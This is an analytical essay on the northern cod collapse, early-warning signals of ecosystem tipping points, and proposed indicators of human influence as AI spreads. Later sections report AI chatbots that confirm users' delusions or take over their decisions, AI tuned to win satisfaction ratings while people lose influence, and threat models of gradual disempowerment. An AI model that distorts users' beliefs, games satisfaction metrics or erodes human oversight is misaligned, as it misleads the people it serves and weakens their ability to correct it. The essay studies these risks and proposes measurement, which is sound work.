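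Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets near the coast and wait for cod to arrive, had noticed trouble sooner, as their catches fell during the 1980s. In 1986 Derek Keats and two other biologists at Memorial University, working for an association of inshore fishers, argued that the government was overestimating the stock. Officials could attribute the falling inshore catches to cold water keeping cod offshore. But surveys by government research vessels, which trawl at random positions, also showed much less growth in the stock than commercial catch rates implied.

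Politics probably explains part of the delay. According to Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), 83% of Newfoundland's fishermen had not finished secondary school, which would have made it hard for many of them to find other work. The scientists also worked for the department that managed the fishery. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* describes how that department replaced an independent research board in 1979.

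After the autumn 1991 survey found far fewer fish, the government cut the 1992 quota from 185,000 to 120,000 tonnes. On 2 July it announced a two-year moratorium, which eliminated about 30,000 jobs and lasted until 2024. The spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) had fallen by more than 90% and kept shrinking until 1995.

### Why catch rates stayed high

The simplest index of abundance from a commercial fishery is the year's total catch divided by the total fishing effort, for example in hours of trawling. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, note that this ratio tracks the stock only under certain assumptions. A more general relation is

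U = q × N^β.

U is the catch rate, N is the number of fish, and q is how easily the fleet catches them. If β is 1, halving the number of fish halves the catch rate. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, a pattern fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

| Fish left | Catch rate if β = 1 | Catch rate if β = 0.7 | Catch rate if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 81% |
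| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 25% |

With β at 0.3, a 90% fall in the number of fish only halves the catch rate. Managers who assumed β was 1 would think half the fish were left, five times the true number. If they then set the quota at a fifth of that estimate, the fleet would be allowed to catch every remaining fish. An exponent of 0.3 is extreme. Shelton Harley, Ransom Myers and Alistair Dunn (2001) compared catch rates with surveys for many stocks and estimated average exponents of about 0.64 to 0.75.

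Cod gather in dense groups, and a shrinking stock can form fewer groups that are just as dense. Trawlers go where the groups are, so their catch rates reflect the density of a group more than the number of groups. George Rose and David Kulka (1999) found that the remaining northern cod packed together so tightly during the decline that catch rates rose. Even in the mid-1990s, when the stock was near its lowest point, small inshore test fisheries had catch rates above normal commercial levels.

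Better sonar, navigation and gear also raise q. If a fleet's fishing power grows by 5% a year, it is 63% higher after ten years. Even with β at 1, the catch rate would then stay steady over the decade if the stock fell by 39%.

Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, concluded that relying on commercial catch rates creates a serious risk of overestimating a stock, and that governments should keep paying for independent surveys. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone and found that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years. But Shelton found no evidence that a wrong assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

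The 1989 quota partly supports Shelton. The government set it at nearly twice what its own rule implied, after scientists had already corrected much of their error. Catch rates probably helped to hide the decline in earlier years, when cuts would have been less painful, but they can't explain why the government cut so little once it knew about the decline.

### Overfishing or a colder sea

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers (1994) blamed overfishing for the collapse and found little support for environmental explanations, including the claim that too few young cod had survived to replace those the fleet caught. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They detected no drop in the number of young fish, although their test would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

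Other scientists thought that natural deaths had suddenly increased. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, questioned that conclusion because it relied on the assumption that a survey's errors for different age groups were independent. A survey vessel that misses a large group of cod will undercount several ages at once, and the fish it missed can be mistaken for dead ones.

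The environment did change, however. The early 1990s were the coldest period off Newfoundland in seven decades, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In the government's current model, natural mortality peaks at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which 92% of cod aged five and over would die within a year. But the model can count unreported catches as natural deaths, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the responsible department, accepts that it cannot rule this out.

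Overfishing probably came first, since the fleet was already catching far too much in 1989, before the capelin collapsed. Cold and hunger may then have made the cod's collapse deeper and its recovery slower. Northern cod is one of the most studied fish stocks in the world, yet more than thirty years later scientists cannot say how much each cause contributed.

### A healthier status from a lower limit

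Canada classifies a fish stock by comparing its spawning stock with a limit below which the stock suffers serious harm. Stocks below the limit are in the Critical Zone, and those above it are in the Cautious or Healthy Zone. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was its average spawning stock in the 1980s.

In October 2023 a scientific review extended the model back to 1954 and changed the limit to 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) gives the stock's status in 2021 under both models. Dividing each model's stock estimate by its ratio to the limit gives that model's limit.

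| Year and model | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| 2021, new model | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

The new model estimated slightly fewer cod for 2021 than the old one did, but the stock left the Critical Zone because the limit had fallen by 60%. The department acknowledged this in the review, and an official told a parliamentary committee in October 2024 that the review had "essentially lowered the limit reference point" (openparliament.ca, 2024). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one. By the figures above, the old limit was about 150% higher. The intended meaning may have been that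 the new limit is 40% of the old.

The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 because of the stock's new status. That year's assessment gave a 22% chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone, and a 62% chance that it would shrink by 2027 even without fishing. The stock has grown instead, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), which gives a 70% chance that it is in the Healthy Zone. Capelin have also done better than scientists expected. In June 2026 the government raised quotas by 55%, to about 59,000 tonnes a year, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’* (2026).

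Between the old assessment for 2021 and the one for 2026, the ratio of the stock to its limit rose by a factor of 4.4. The estimated stock grew by a factor of 1.3, and the reduction in the limit accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3. Against the old limit, the ratio in 2026 would be 0.69, and the stock would still be in the Critical Zone. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), a campaign group's press release, is right that the new label is mostly due to the new benchmarks. But it goes too far in denying any meaningful increase in cod, since the estimated stock has grown by 58% since 2024 while the limit fell by only 14%.

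That growth is uncertain. In 2024 scientists estimated that the spawning stock had shrunk from 462,000 tonnes in 2022 to 342,000 in 2024. In 2026 they estimated that it had grown over the same two years, from 284,000 tonnes to 338,000. By then they had dropped recent data from tagged fish, which conflicted with the surveys and reported catches for reasons nobody has yet explained.

A lower limit may still be right, because the 1980s average was only a rough stand-in for the point of serious harm and the stock now produces about 80% as many young fish as before the collapse. But *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025), by a scientist at the department, recommended against the new type of limit because it is too sensitive to assumptions. Models with different assumptions about natural deaths gave limits that varied by about 260,000 tonnes, which is more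 than the 2026 limit itself. A limit based on the production of young fish varied by only 48,000 tonnes.

The new limit also tends to fall when more cod die of natural causes, because a less productive sea supports a smaller ideal stock. The stock's official status can therefore improve when conditions for cod get worse, even if the number of fish stays the same. The department has warned about this effect and admits that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the number of fish justifies.

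### Indicators that AI could keep high

The catch rates came from the same trawlers that were depleting the stock. Output growth and user satisfaction would have the same weakness as indicators of human influence. Companies collect ratings from people who still use their products, and can train AI systems to earn higher ones. Someone who has given up on a service leaves no rating, just as a trawler's catch rate does not reflect the empty waters it never visits.

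Suppose a benefits office hands its decisions to an AI system, and over ten years the number of staff who can overturn a decision falls from 100 to 10. If the system is quick and polite, claimants' satisfaction might rise from 80% to 90%. Satisfaction would fall only after many claimants had failed to get a reversal they needed, and by then the office might have nobody left who knew how to judge a claim.

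For AI, the equivalent of a research vessel would be a survey whose results do not depend on where AI is doing well. An auditor could choose offices at random, submit test appeals and count how many reach a person with the power to change the outcome. Statisticians could ask a random sample of all residents, including those who avoid AI, whether they had tried to change a decision by an employer or a public body, and what happened. Organisations could switch off their AI systems on a day chosen by an outsider to find out what their staff can still do. These measurements would have to start early, since nobody can later measure how much influence people had before AI spread.

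They would not be enough by themselves, as the 1989 quota shows. A government could commit in advance to act at a certain reading, but it would then need to set a limit, and could face the same problem as with the cod. If officials based the minimum level of human influence on what an automated economy could support, the minimum would fall as automation spread, and a country could move into a healthy zone without its people regaining any influence. Publishing each new reading against both the current and the original minimum would reveal the change, as the figure of 0.69 does for cod.

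## Early-warning signals of ecosystem collapse

Some ecologists measure how quickly an ecosystem recovers from small disturbances, because recovery should slow near some tipping points. Ordinary fluctuations could then show that a tipping point is near even when nobody knows where it is. A similar method would be useful for estimating the risk of AI disempowerment, whose thresholds are also unknown. The ecological method worked in a lake where ecologists had caused the shift themselves, but it has mostly failed on ordinary monitoring records.

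### Critical slowing down

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly, and once the bowl is flat it does not return. Ecologists call this slower return critical slowing down. It also occurs in the cubic equation from the climate models, where the pull towards the untipped state falls to zero at the threshold.

The simplest mathematical version is

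xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + noise.

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next. New shocks are independent of the current state, so the variance V must satisfy V = a²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the shocks. This gives

V = σ² / (1 − a²).

| Autocorrelation (a) | Share of a shock left after five readings | Variance, if σ² = 1 |
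|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50 |

A rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large, even if the shocks stay the same size. Analysts usually calculate both quantities in a window that slides along the record and treat a steady rise as a warning.

Variance alone is ambiguous, because it also quadruples if the variance of the disturbances, σ², quadruples. Autocorrelation depends on the time between readings. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in daily readings becomes a rise from about 0 to only 0.04 (0.9³⁰) in monthly readings, because disturbances have almost entirely faded by the next reading.

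### An experiment in two lakes

For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) deliberately caused a regime shift in Peter Lake, Michigan, and kept Paul Lake as a control. The two were basins of a single lake until a dike separated them, according to *Time scale of resilience loss*.

At first, small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. Carpenter and colleagues added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009, when the bass also produced about 1,300 young. As the bass multiplied, the small fish hid near the shore and then became scarce. Larger water fleas, which those fish would have eaten, became more common and grazed on the algae. Paul Lake, which had the same weather, already had a food web dominated by bass. Floating sensors in both lakes recorded chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, every five minutes.

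In Peter Lake, slow fluctuations in chlorophyll began to outweigh fast ones in late 2008. Variance was high for most of 2009 and in early 2010. Autocorrelation came close to 1 in July 2009 and again early in the 2010 season. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the warnings had appeared more than a year before the transition was complete.

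That lead time is measured to the end of the transition, though, and the food web was already changing when the signals appeared. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the shift at that point. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal. They changed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a control that could rule out the weather as a cause. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that such intensive monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

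### Tests on ordinary records

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested four indicators on five well-studied lakes that had changed abruptly. At least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, but four independent coin tosses would produce at least one head in 15 of 16 cases on average. Of the 64 trends, 44% failed to show the expected pattern, and only three of the 64 were statistically significant in more than half of the comparisons with simulated records with no approaching transition.

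Marten Scheffer, who helped develop the theory, told Resource (2017), a Dutch university magazine, that nobody can predict a shift because chance plays a part. He said he and his colleagues now speak of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. This is a more modest aim because measuring resilience doesn't require predicting a shift, just as a doctor can measure a patient's fitness without predicting a heart attack.

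A larger test, *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016), covered 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records were 25 to 264 years long. Burthe and colleagues looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed significantly, and counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

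| Outcome | Variance (170 cases) | Autocorrelation (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning followed by a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning without a turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point without a warning | 38% | 40% |

These figures imply that about one variance warning in seven was correct, and that about four in five turning points had no such warning. The table leaves out quiet periods without warnings or turning points, so 9% is not the method's overall accuracy. Turning points are also not necessarily tipping points. Burthe and colleagues note that the theory predicts warnings before some smoother changes too, but their results are stronger evidence against using the signals everywhere than against the theory itself.

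In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried to separate tipping points from other abrupt changes. They studied plankton in nine lakes, treating the plant-like and animal plankton in each lake as separate groups. Only four of the 18 groups met their criteria for a tipping point. They then tested the warning signals on 44 records from groups approaching a tipping point and 242 from groups that were not.

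The best method combined several species and classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones correctly. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. The classic method, a sliding window on one species, classified only 29% of yearly records correctly. The results were this weak even though O'Brien and colleagues had prepared the data in whatever way gave each method its best results on the lakes that tipped.

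O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. One version caught 92% of the monthly records that preceded a tipping point, but wrongly raised an alarm for 80% of the others. With 44 records that preceded a tipping point and 242 that did not, those rates would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of the alarms would be right, compared with 15% if the model raised an alarm for every record. A version trained on rescaled data raised too few alarms, catching only 12% of the approaching transitions. EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting the model to each system first, but O'Brien and colleagues deliberately skipped this step to test whether it worked in general.

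### Are there thresholds to detect?

Poor results from early-warning signals are less surprising if most ecosystems have no tipping point to approach. Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses with 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight, but only three of those fitted the pattern expected from a threshold. None of the 36 had responses that fell into two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems jumped from one state to another.

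Other researchers replied that pooling many ecosystems can hide thresholds. If lakes tip at different pollution levels, their average response may rise smoothly even though each lake changes abruptly. Hillebrand's own simulations support this objection, since moderate noise hid thresholds that his team had built into the data. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term records, reports that several ecosystems reorganised in the past as their environment changed. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* attributes part of the dispute to differences in scale and method.

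The evidence therefore suggests that managers can seldom find thresholds in time, though it doesn't show that thresholds are rare. It also shows that serious damage can happen without one. In the idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, while their idea of a healthy ecosystem shifts too.

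### Silent collapses and false alarms

An ecosystem can collapse suddenly without warning. The ball-in-a-bowl picture assumes a smooth bowl that flattens gradually. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in 2010 that many ecological systems lack this smooth shape because their internal dynamics are nonlinear and their environment varies. Their simulations of several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions showed that a shift could occur without the usual signals.

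Early-warning signals can also fail in ecosystems whose dynamics are smooth. A large enough shock can tip even a very stable ecosystem, and if conditions change too quickly, an ecosystem may tip before its stability has weakened. The standard calculation breaks down in both cases, according to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*. In systems with several interacting variables, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

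False alarms also have several causes. Autocorrelation can rise in a system that is not losing stability if the shocks become more alike from one reading to the next, for instance because bad weather lasts longer. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats this kind of changing noise as the hardest test for any theory of early warnings. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce the signals but have no critical transition.

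### Testing only on collapses

Researchers have often tested the signals on historical collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why this can make a useless signal look good. It compares the mistake to a California trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description. Even if correct, that figure is not the probability that a person who matches is innocent, because a large population may contain several matches.

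Boettiger and Hastings showed the equivalent error in ecology by simulating animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. To fall below the critical size by chance, a population must suffer a run of losses in quick succession. During such a run, successive readings are similar and far from the average, which raises both indicators.

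At the time of the warning, each population was still more likely to recover than to die out, so the later collapses don't show that the warnings were successful. A study of only the 266 collapses would not reveal how many other populations had a similar run of losses and recovered.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an equation for a system approaching a tipping point to each of the 266 records, and found no false detections. They caution that this approach may also be subject to the bias. The safest remedy is to run an experiment with many copies of the system and count all the outcomes. Carpenter's experiment had only one treated lake, but it avoided the worst of the bias because he and his colleagues chose the lake before it changed.

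### Beehives and newer machine learning

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used 2018 records from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy, five that collapsed and five that survived. The colonies that collapsed had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite, while beekeepers treated the other five. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

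In models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foraging bees leads to a tipping point with critical slowing down. But in simulations, the warning signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, even with frequent readings. A one-year record never gave a lasting signal, and an infested colony can die within a year or two.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen colony that later collapsed had a stronger warning trend than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would give 50%.

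| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

The best indicator, a falling temperature, was also the simplest. Even so, all five healthy hives crossed the alarm level that Proverbio and colleagues chose for the daily data, while only three of the five that collapsed did. With so few hives, a score of 66% could easily be luck, and the low scores do not prove the signals useless.

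Part of the difficulty was that hive temperature was an unreliable proxy for colony size. Bees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer. In some hives the temperature held steady while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony was stable or growing. Counting the bees directly would be better, but a trained observer would have to inspect every comb at night.

Machine learning has improved since EWSNet. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports that newer models can give warnings earlier than critical slowing down does, and sometimes put the probability of tipping at 100% well in advance. They still raise false alarms in cases unlike their training data. In-context learning has helped models trained on one kind of tipping recognise other kinds with reasonable skill. But developers still need a representative set of systems that did not tip to train the model not to give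 false warnings.

### Signals in data on human influence

An early-warning signal for gradual disempowerment would need a long and frequent record, a stable background and the right kind of transition. The record could be long enough for a single office but probably not for a country. Suppose that when a government departs from what voters want, half of the gap remains a year later, which gives a yearly autocorrelation of 0.5. To detect a rise to 0.7 with reasonable confidence, a statistician would need about 126 yearly readings before the change and as many after it, or roughly 250 years of data. Even daily readings would have to span well over a century, because a slow system barely changes from one day to the next. But if a benefits office corrects half of its backlog of errors within a day, the statistician would need only about 250 days of data.

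The background would be harder to keep stable because each new version of an AI system could change how many errors an office makes, which would alter the variance for reasons unrelated to human influence. If AI also spreads faster than institutions can adjust, the assumption of slow change fails. Offices that adopt AI at different times could serve as controls for one another, as Paul Lake was the control for Peter Lake. Countries would be poorer controls because AI is likely to reach many of them at about the same time.

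Nobody knows whether a loss of human influence to AI would be the kind of transition that early-warning signals precede. The reinforcing links that Kulveit and his co-authors describe could create a tipping point, but people could also lose influence smoothly, in which case the signals might never appear. Their absence would therefore be weak evidence of safety. A test of the signals on past losses of influence would also have to include institutions that came under similar pressure but kept people in charge, to avoid the bias that Boettiger and Hastings describe.

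Measuring recovery directly would avoid some of these problems. An auditor could place harmless errors in a random sample of an office's files and measure how long staff take to find and correct them. If the typical time rose from three days to fifteen as AI took over more of the work, people would be losing their ability to correct the system, whether or not a tipping point was near. Recovery time would indicate resilience in Scheffer's sense, but it would not give a date or probability for the loss of human control.

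## Indicators and models of human influence as AI spreads

The time an office needs to correct planted errors is one possible measure of human influence. Kulveit and his co-authors proposed about a dozen others in 2025. Some of these now have data, but mostly on how much people use AI, which is easier to measure than how much say people still have. Other researchers have begun to write equations for the loss of human skill and agency, but they have little evidence on influence itself.

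### The proposed metrics

The table lists the main proposals and the kind of data available for each.

| Proposed metric | Example of existing data | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Official series going back decades | How much the economy pays for people's work |
| AI's share of GDP | No separate line in national accounts | Use |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | No standard public count | Use, and some influence |
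| Popular content made by AI | Counts by platforms that can detect it | Use |
| Depth of relationships between people and AI | A week of chatbot conversations | Use, and AI's influence on individuals |
| Complexity of laws | The text of the laws | Whether citizens can follow the law |
| Effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Comparisons of opinion polls with later policy | Influence |

Labour's share of GDP has the longest record. Kulveit and his co-authors put it at around 60% in the US and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. By these two measures, people do most of the work and buy most of what the economy produces.

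A falling labour share does not necessarily mean lower pay. If AI doubled GDP while the wage bill stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 60% to 30%, although workers could buy as much as before. The fall would reflect relative disempowerment, which average consumption does not measure. But labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in industries with little competition. And it can hold steady while people lose influence, for example if companies keep well-paid staff to approve decisions they no longer understand.

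Kulveit and his co-authors also want statisticians to count AI separately from labour and capital. National accounts divide what a company earns from AI between its employees' pay and its owners' profits, so they don't show AI's total share of income.

They also suggest tracking the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI. Suppose a company reported that AI had led a quarter of its research projects this year, up from almost none the year before. Leading a project is closer to influence than helping with it, but the figure would not show who chose the research goals or how often a supervisor overruled the AI. If AI models also judged who had led each project, the figure could change just because they judged differently.

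*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) suggests a way to separate use from control. It multiplies a system's decision rate by the decisions' average impact, by how widely they take effect, and by φ, the fraction that take effect without anyone outside the system being able to reverse them in practice. If an AI system issues 1,000 benefit decisions a day and officials properly review 900, φ is 0.1. If they approve all 1,000 unread, φ is effectively 1, although the office's rules have not changed. The paper offers only theory, but an auditor could estimate φ from the share of planted errors that officials fail to stop.

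### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied AI's influence on individual users. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three kinds of potential harm:

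- Reality distortion: Claude could lead the user to a false belief, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending messages that Claude has written word for word.

Potential for reality distortion was the most common of these at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

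Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, but no cases of value judgement distortion. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so if programmers moved to another product, the overall rate for Claude would rise even if the remaining users behaved no differently.

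Among conversations users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues also could not tell whether this rise occurred because Claude had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had begun leaving ratings.

The severity ratings are also somewhat rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. When fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a few such errors could change the rate of severe cases considerably.

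Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm a thumbs-up more often than average. User satisfaction could therefore mislead in the same way as the trawlers' catch rates, and might even rise as the problem got worse.

The study measures AI's influence on people within single conversations, which is different from people's influence over institutions. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, someone can understand the facts and act on their own values in a world that does not respond to them. They suggest the two kinds of influence could be connected because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the joint work reflects its users' values poorly, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Their data do not test this idea.

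### A model of lost skills

People who hand a task to AI may eventually forget how to do it, and then they cannot easily take it back. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this process with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D².

H is human capability, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is AI capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already have some skill. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them relearn even if their capability falls to zero. They forget at rate β as they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people (K is above H) and when others are already delegating.

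Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, 50 times for each level of AI capability. Human capability fell steeply once K passed about 0.85:

| AI capability (K) | Remaining human capability (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They call this an enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey. Across the other settings they tried, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. In the equations alone, the state in which people delegate nothing and keep all their skills remains stable until K reaches 1. The collapse comes earlier in the simulation, at 0.85, because random variation pushes some people into dependence.

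Park and colleagues' claim of irreversibility is weaker than it sounds. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, reasoning that relearning from nothing takes about 1/(αε), which is 100/α. But in their equation, relearning speeds up as skill returns. If people stop delegating completely, solving the equation shows that capability rises from zero to half its full level in about 4.6/α, more than twenty times faster. Their own test is consistent with this, since raising ε 25-fold shortened recovery only 2.8-fold. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because AI remains better than they are, so they keep delegating.

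Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from four studies. After four sessions of using GPT-4 without restrictions, students scored 17% lower in exams without it. Doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found 21% fewer precancerous growths, in relative terms, once it was switched off. The other two studies covered drivers who rely on satellite navigation and pilots who rely on autopilot. In each case, Park and colleagues chose β to match a single observed decline, so the model was bound to fit. For the pilots, they also treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability.

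A larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The first equation, with three parameters, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But Park and colleagues used internet adoption in place of delegation, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points, and 17 of those came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. Because the internet figures replaced the second equation, the test provides no evidence about how delegation grows or whether there is a threshold.

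Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". They estimated K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores. By this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. The model describes where capability eventually settles, so the absence of a collapse since then does not refute it. Exam scores are a poor guide to how much of a job AI can do, and Park and colleagues treat their values of K as upper bounds.

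The policy results are more useful because they depend less on the exact threshold. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubled their remaining capability, from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues also considered the objection that people could put the time they save into other skills. In a version of the model with two skills, doing so helped only while AI was good at one and poor at the other.

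Even a well-tested indicator of human skill would measure capability rather than influence. A skilled doctor has little influence in a hospital that does not let doctors overrule its software, while a minister can have a lot of influence without being able to do civil servants' work. Skill matters to influence mostly because people who have lost their skills cannot tell when to overrule an AI.

### An agency index and a pathway diagram

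Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try to represent influence directly with an index of human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They do not say how to calculate it, and they describe the interval as giving an orientation, "not a calibrated scale". If the index were an average, it would also hide who has the influence, because 0.5 could describe a society in which everyone has some influence or one in which half the people have all of it.

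The index does not measure the chance that a loss of agency becomes permanent. A country could score low today and still have courts, elections and trained officials through which people could recover their influence. Failure to recover by some date would not prove that the loss is permanent either, so anyone claiming that it is irreversible has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

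For probabilities, Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes, which include permanent disempowerment, into those that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that do not:

P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + R.

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss if the catastrophe happens, and R is the probability of reaching a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. Suppose p is 10%, Q is 80% and R is 5%. The total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.05, or 7%. Gradual disempowerment mostly belongs in R, which the formula doesn't break down further. If R were 30% instead, the total would be 32%, and the formula provides no way to choose between the two values of R. It does make a common omission easier to notice, since anyone who estimates only the catastrophe and its aftermath is assuming that R is zero.

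Sienicki and Sienicki recommend estimating narrower probabilities, such as the chance of detecting a specified problem in time and the chance of correcting it once detected. For example, an auditor might find that staff in a benefits office notice 60% of planted errors before any harm is done and correct half of those, or 30% of the total. These rates can be measured now, but applying them to a whole state requires further assumptions.

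*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a simpler approach, borrowed from safety engineering, and describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing autonomy. In the paper's more detailed flowchart, people end up unable to afford basic necessities.

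The diagram helps show where someone could intervene. Because people want capable AI for its benefits, Chin expects most of the work to come later in the chain, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. But Chin assigns no probabilities or severities. The diagram is also hard to reconcile with Chin's description of this risk as non-linear and caused by many interacting agents, since a sequence from hazard to consequence has no obvious place for a captured state that speeds up automation.

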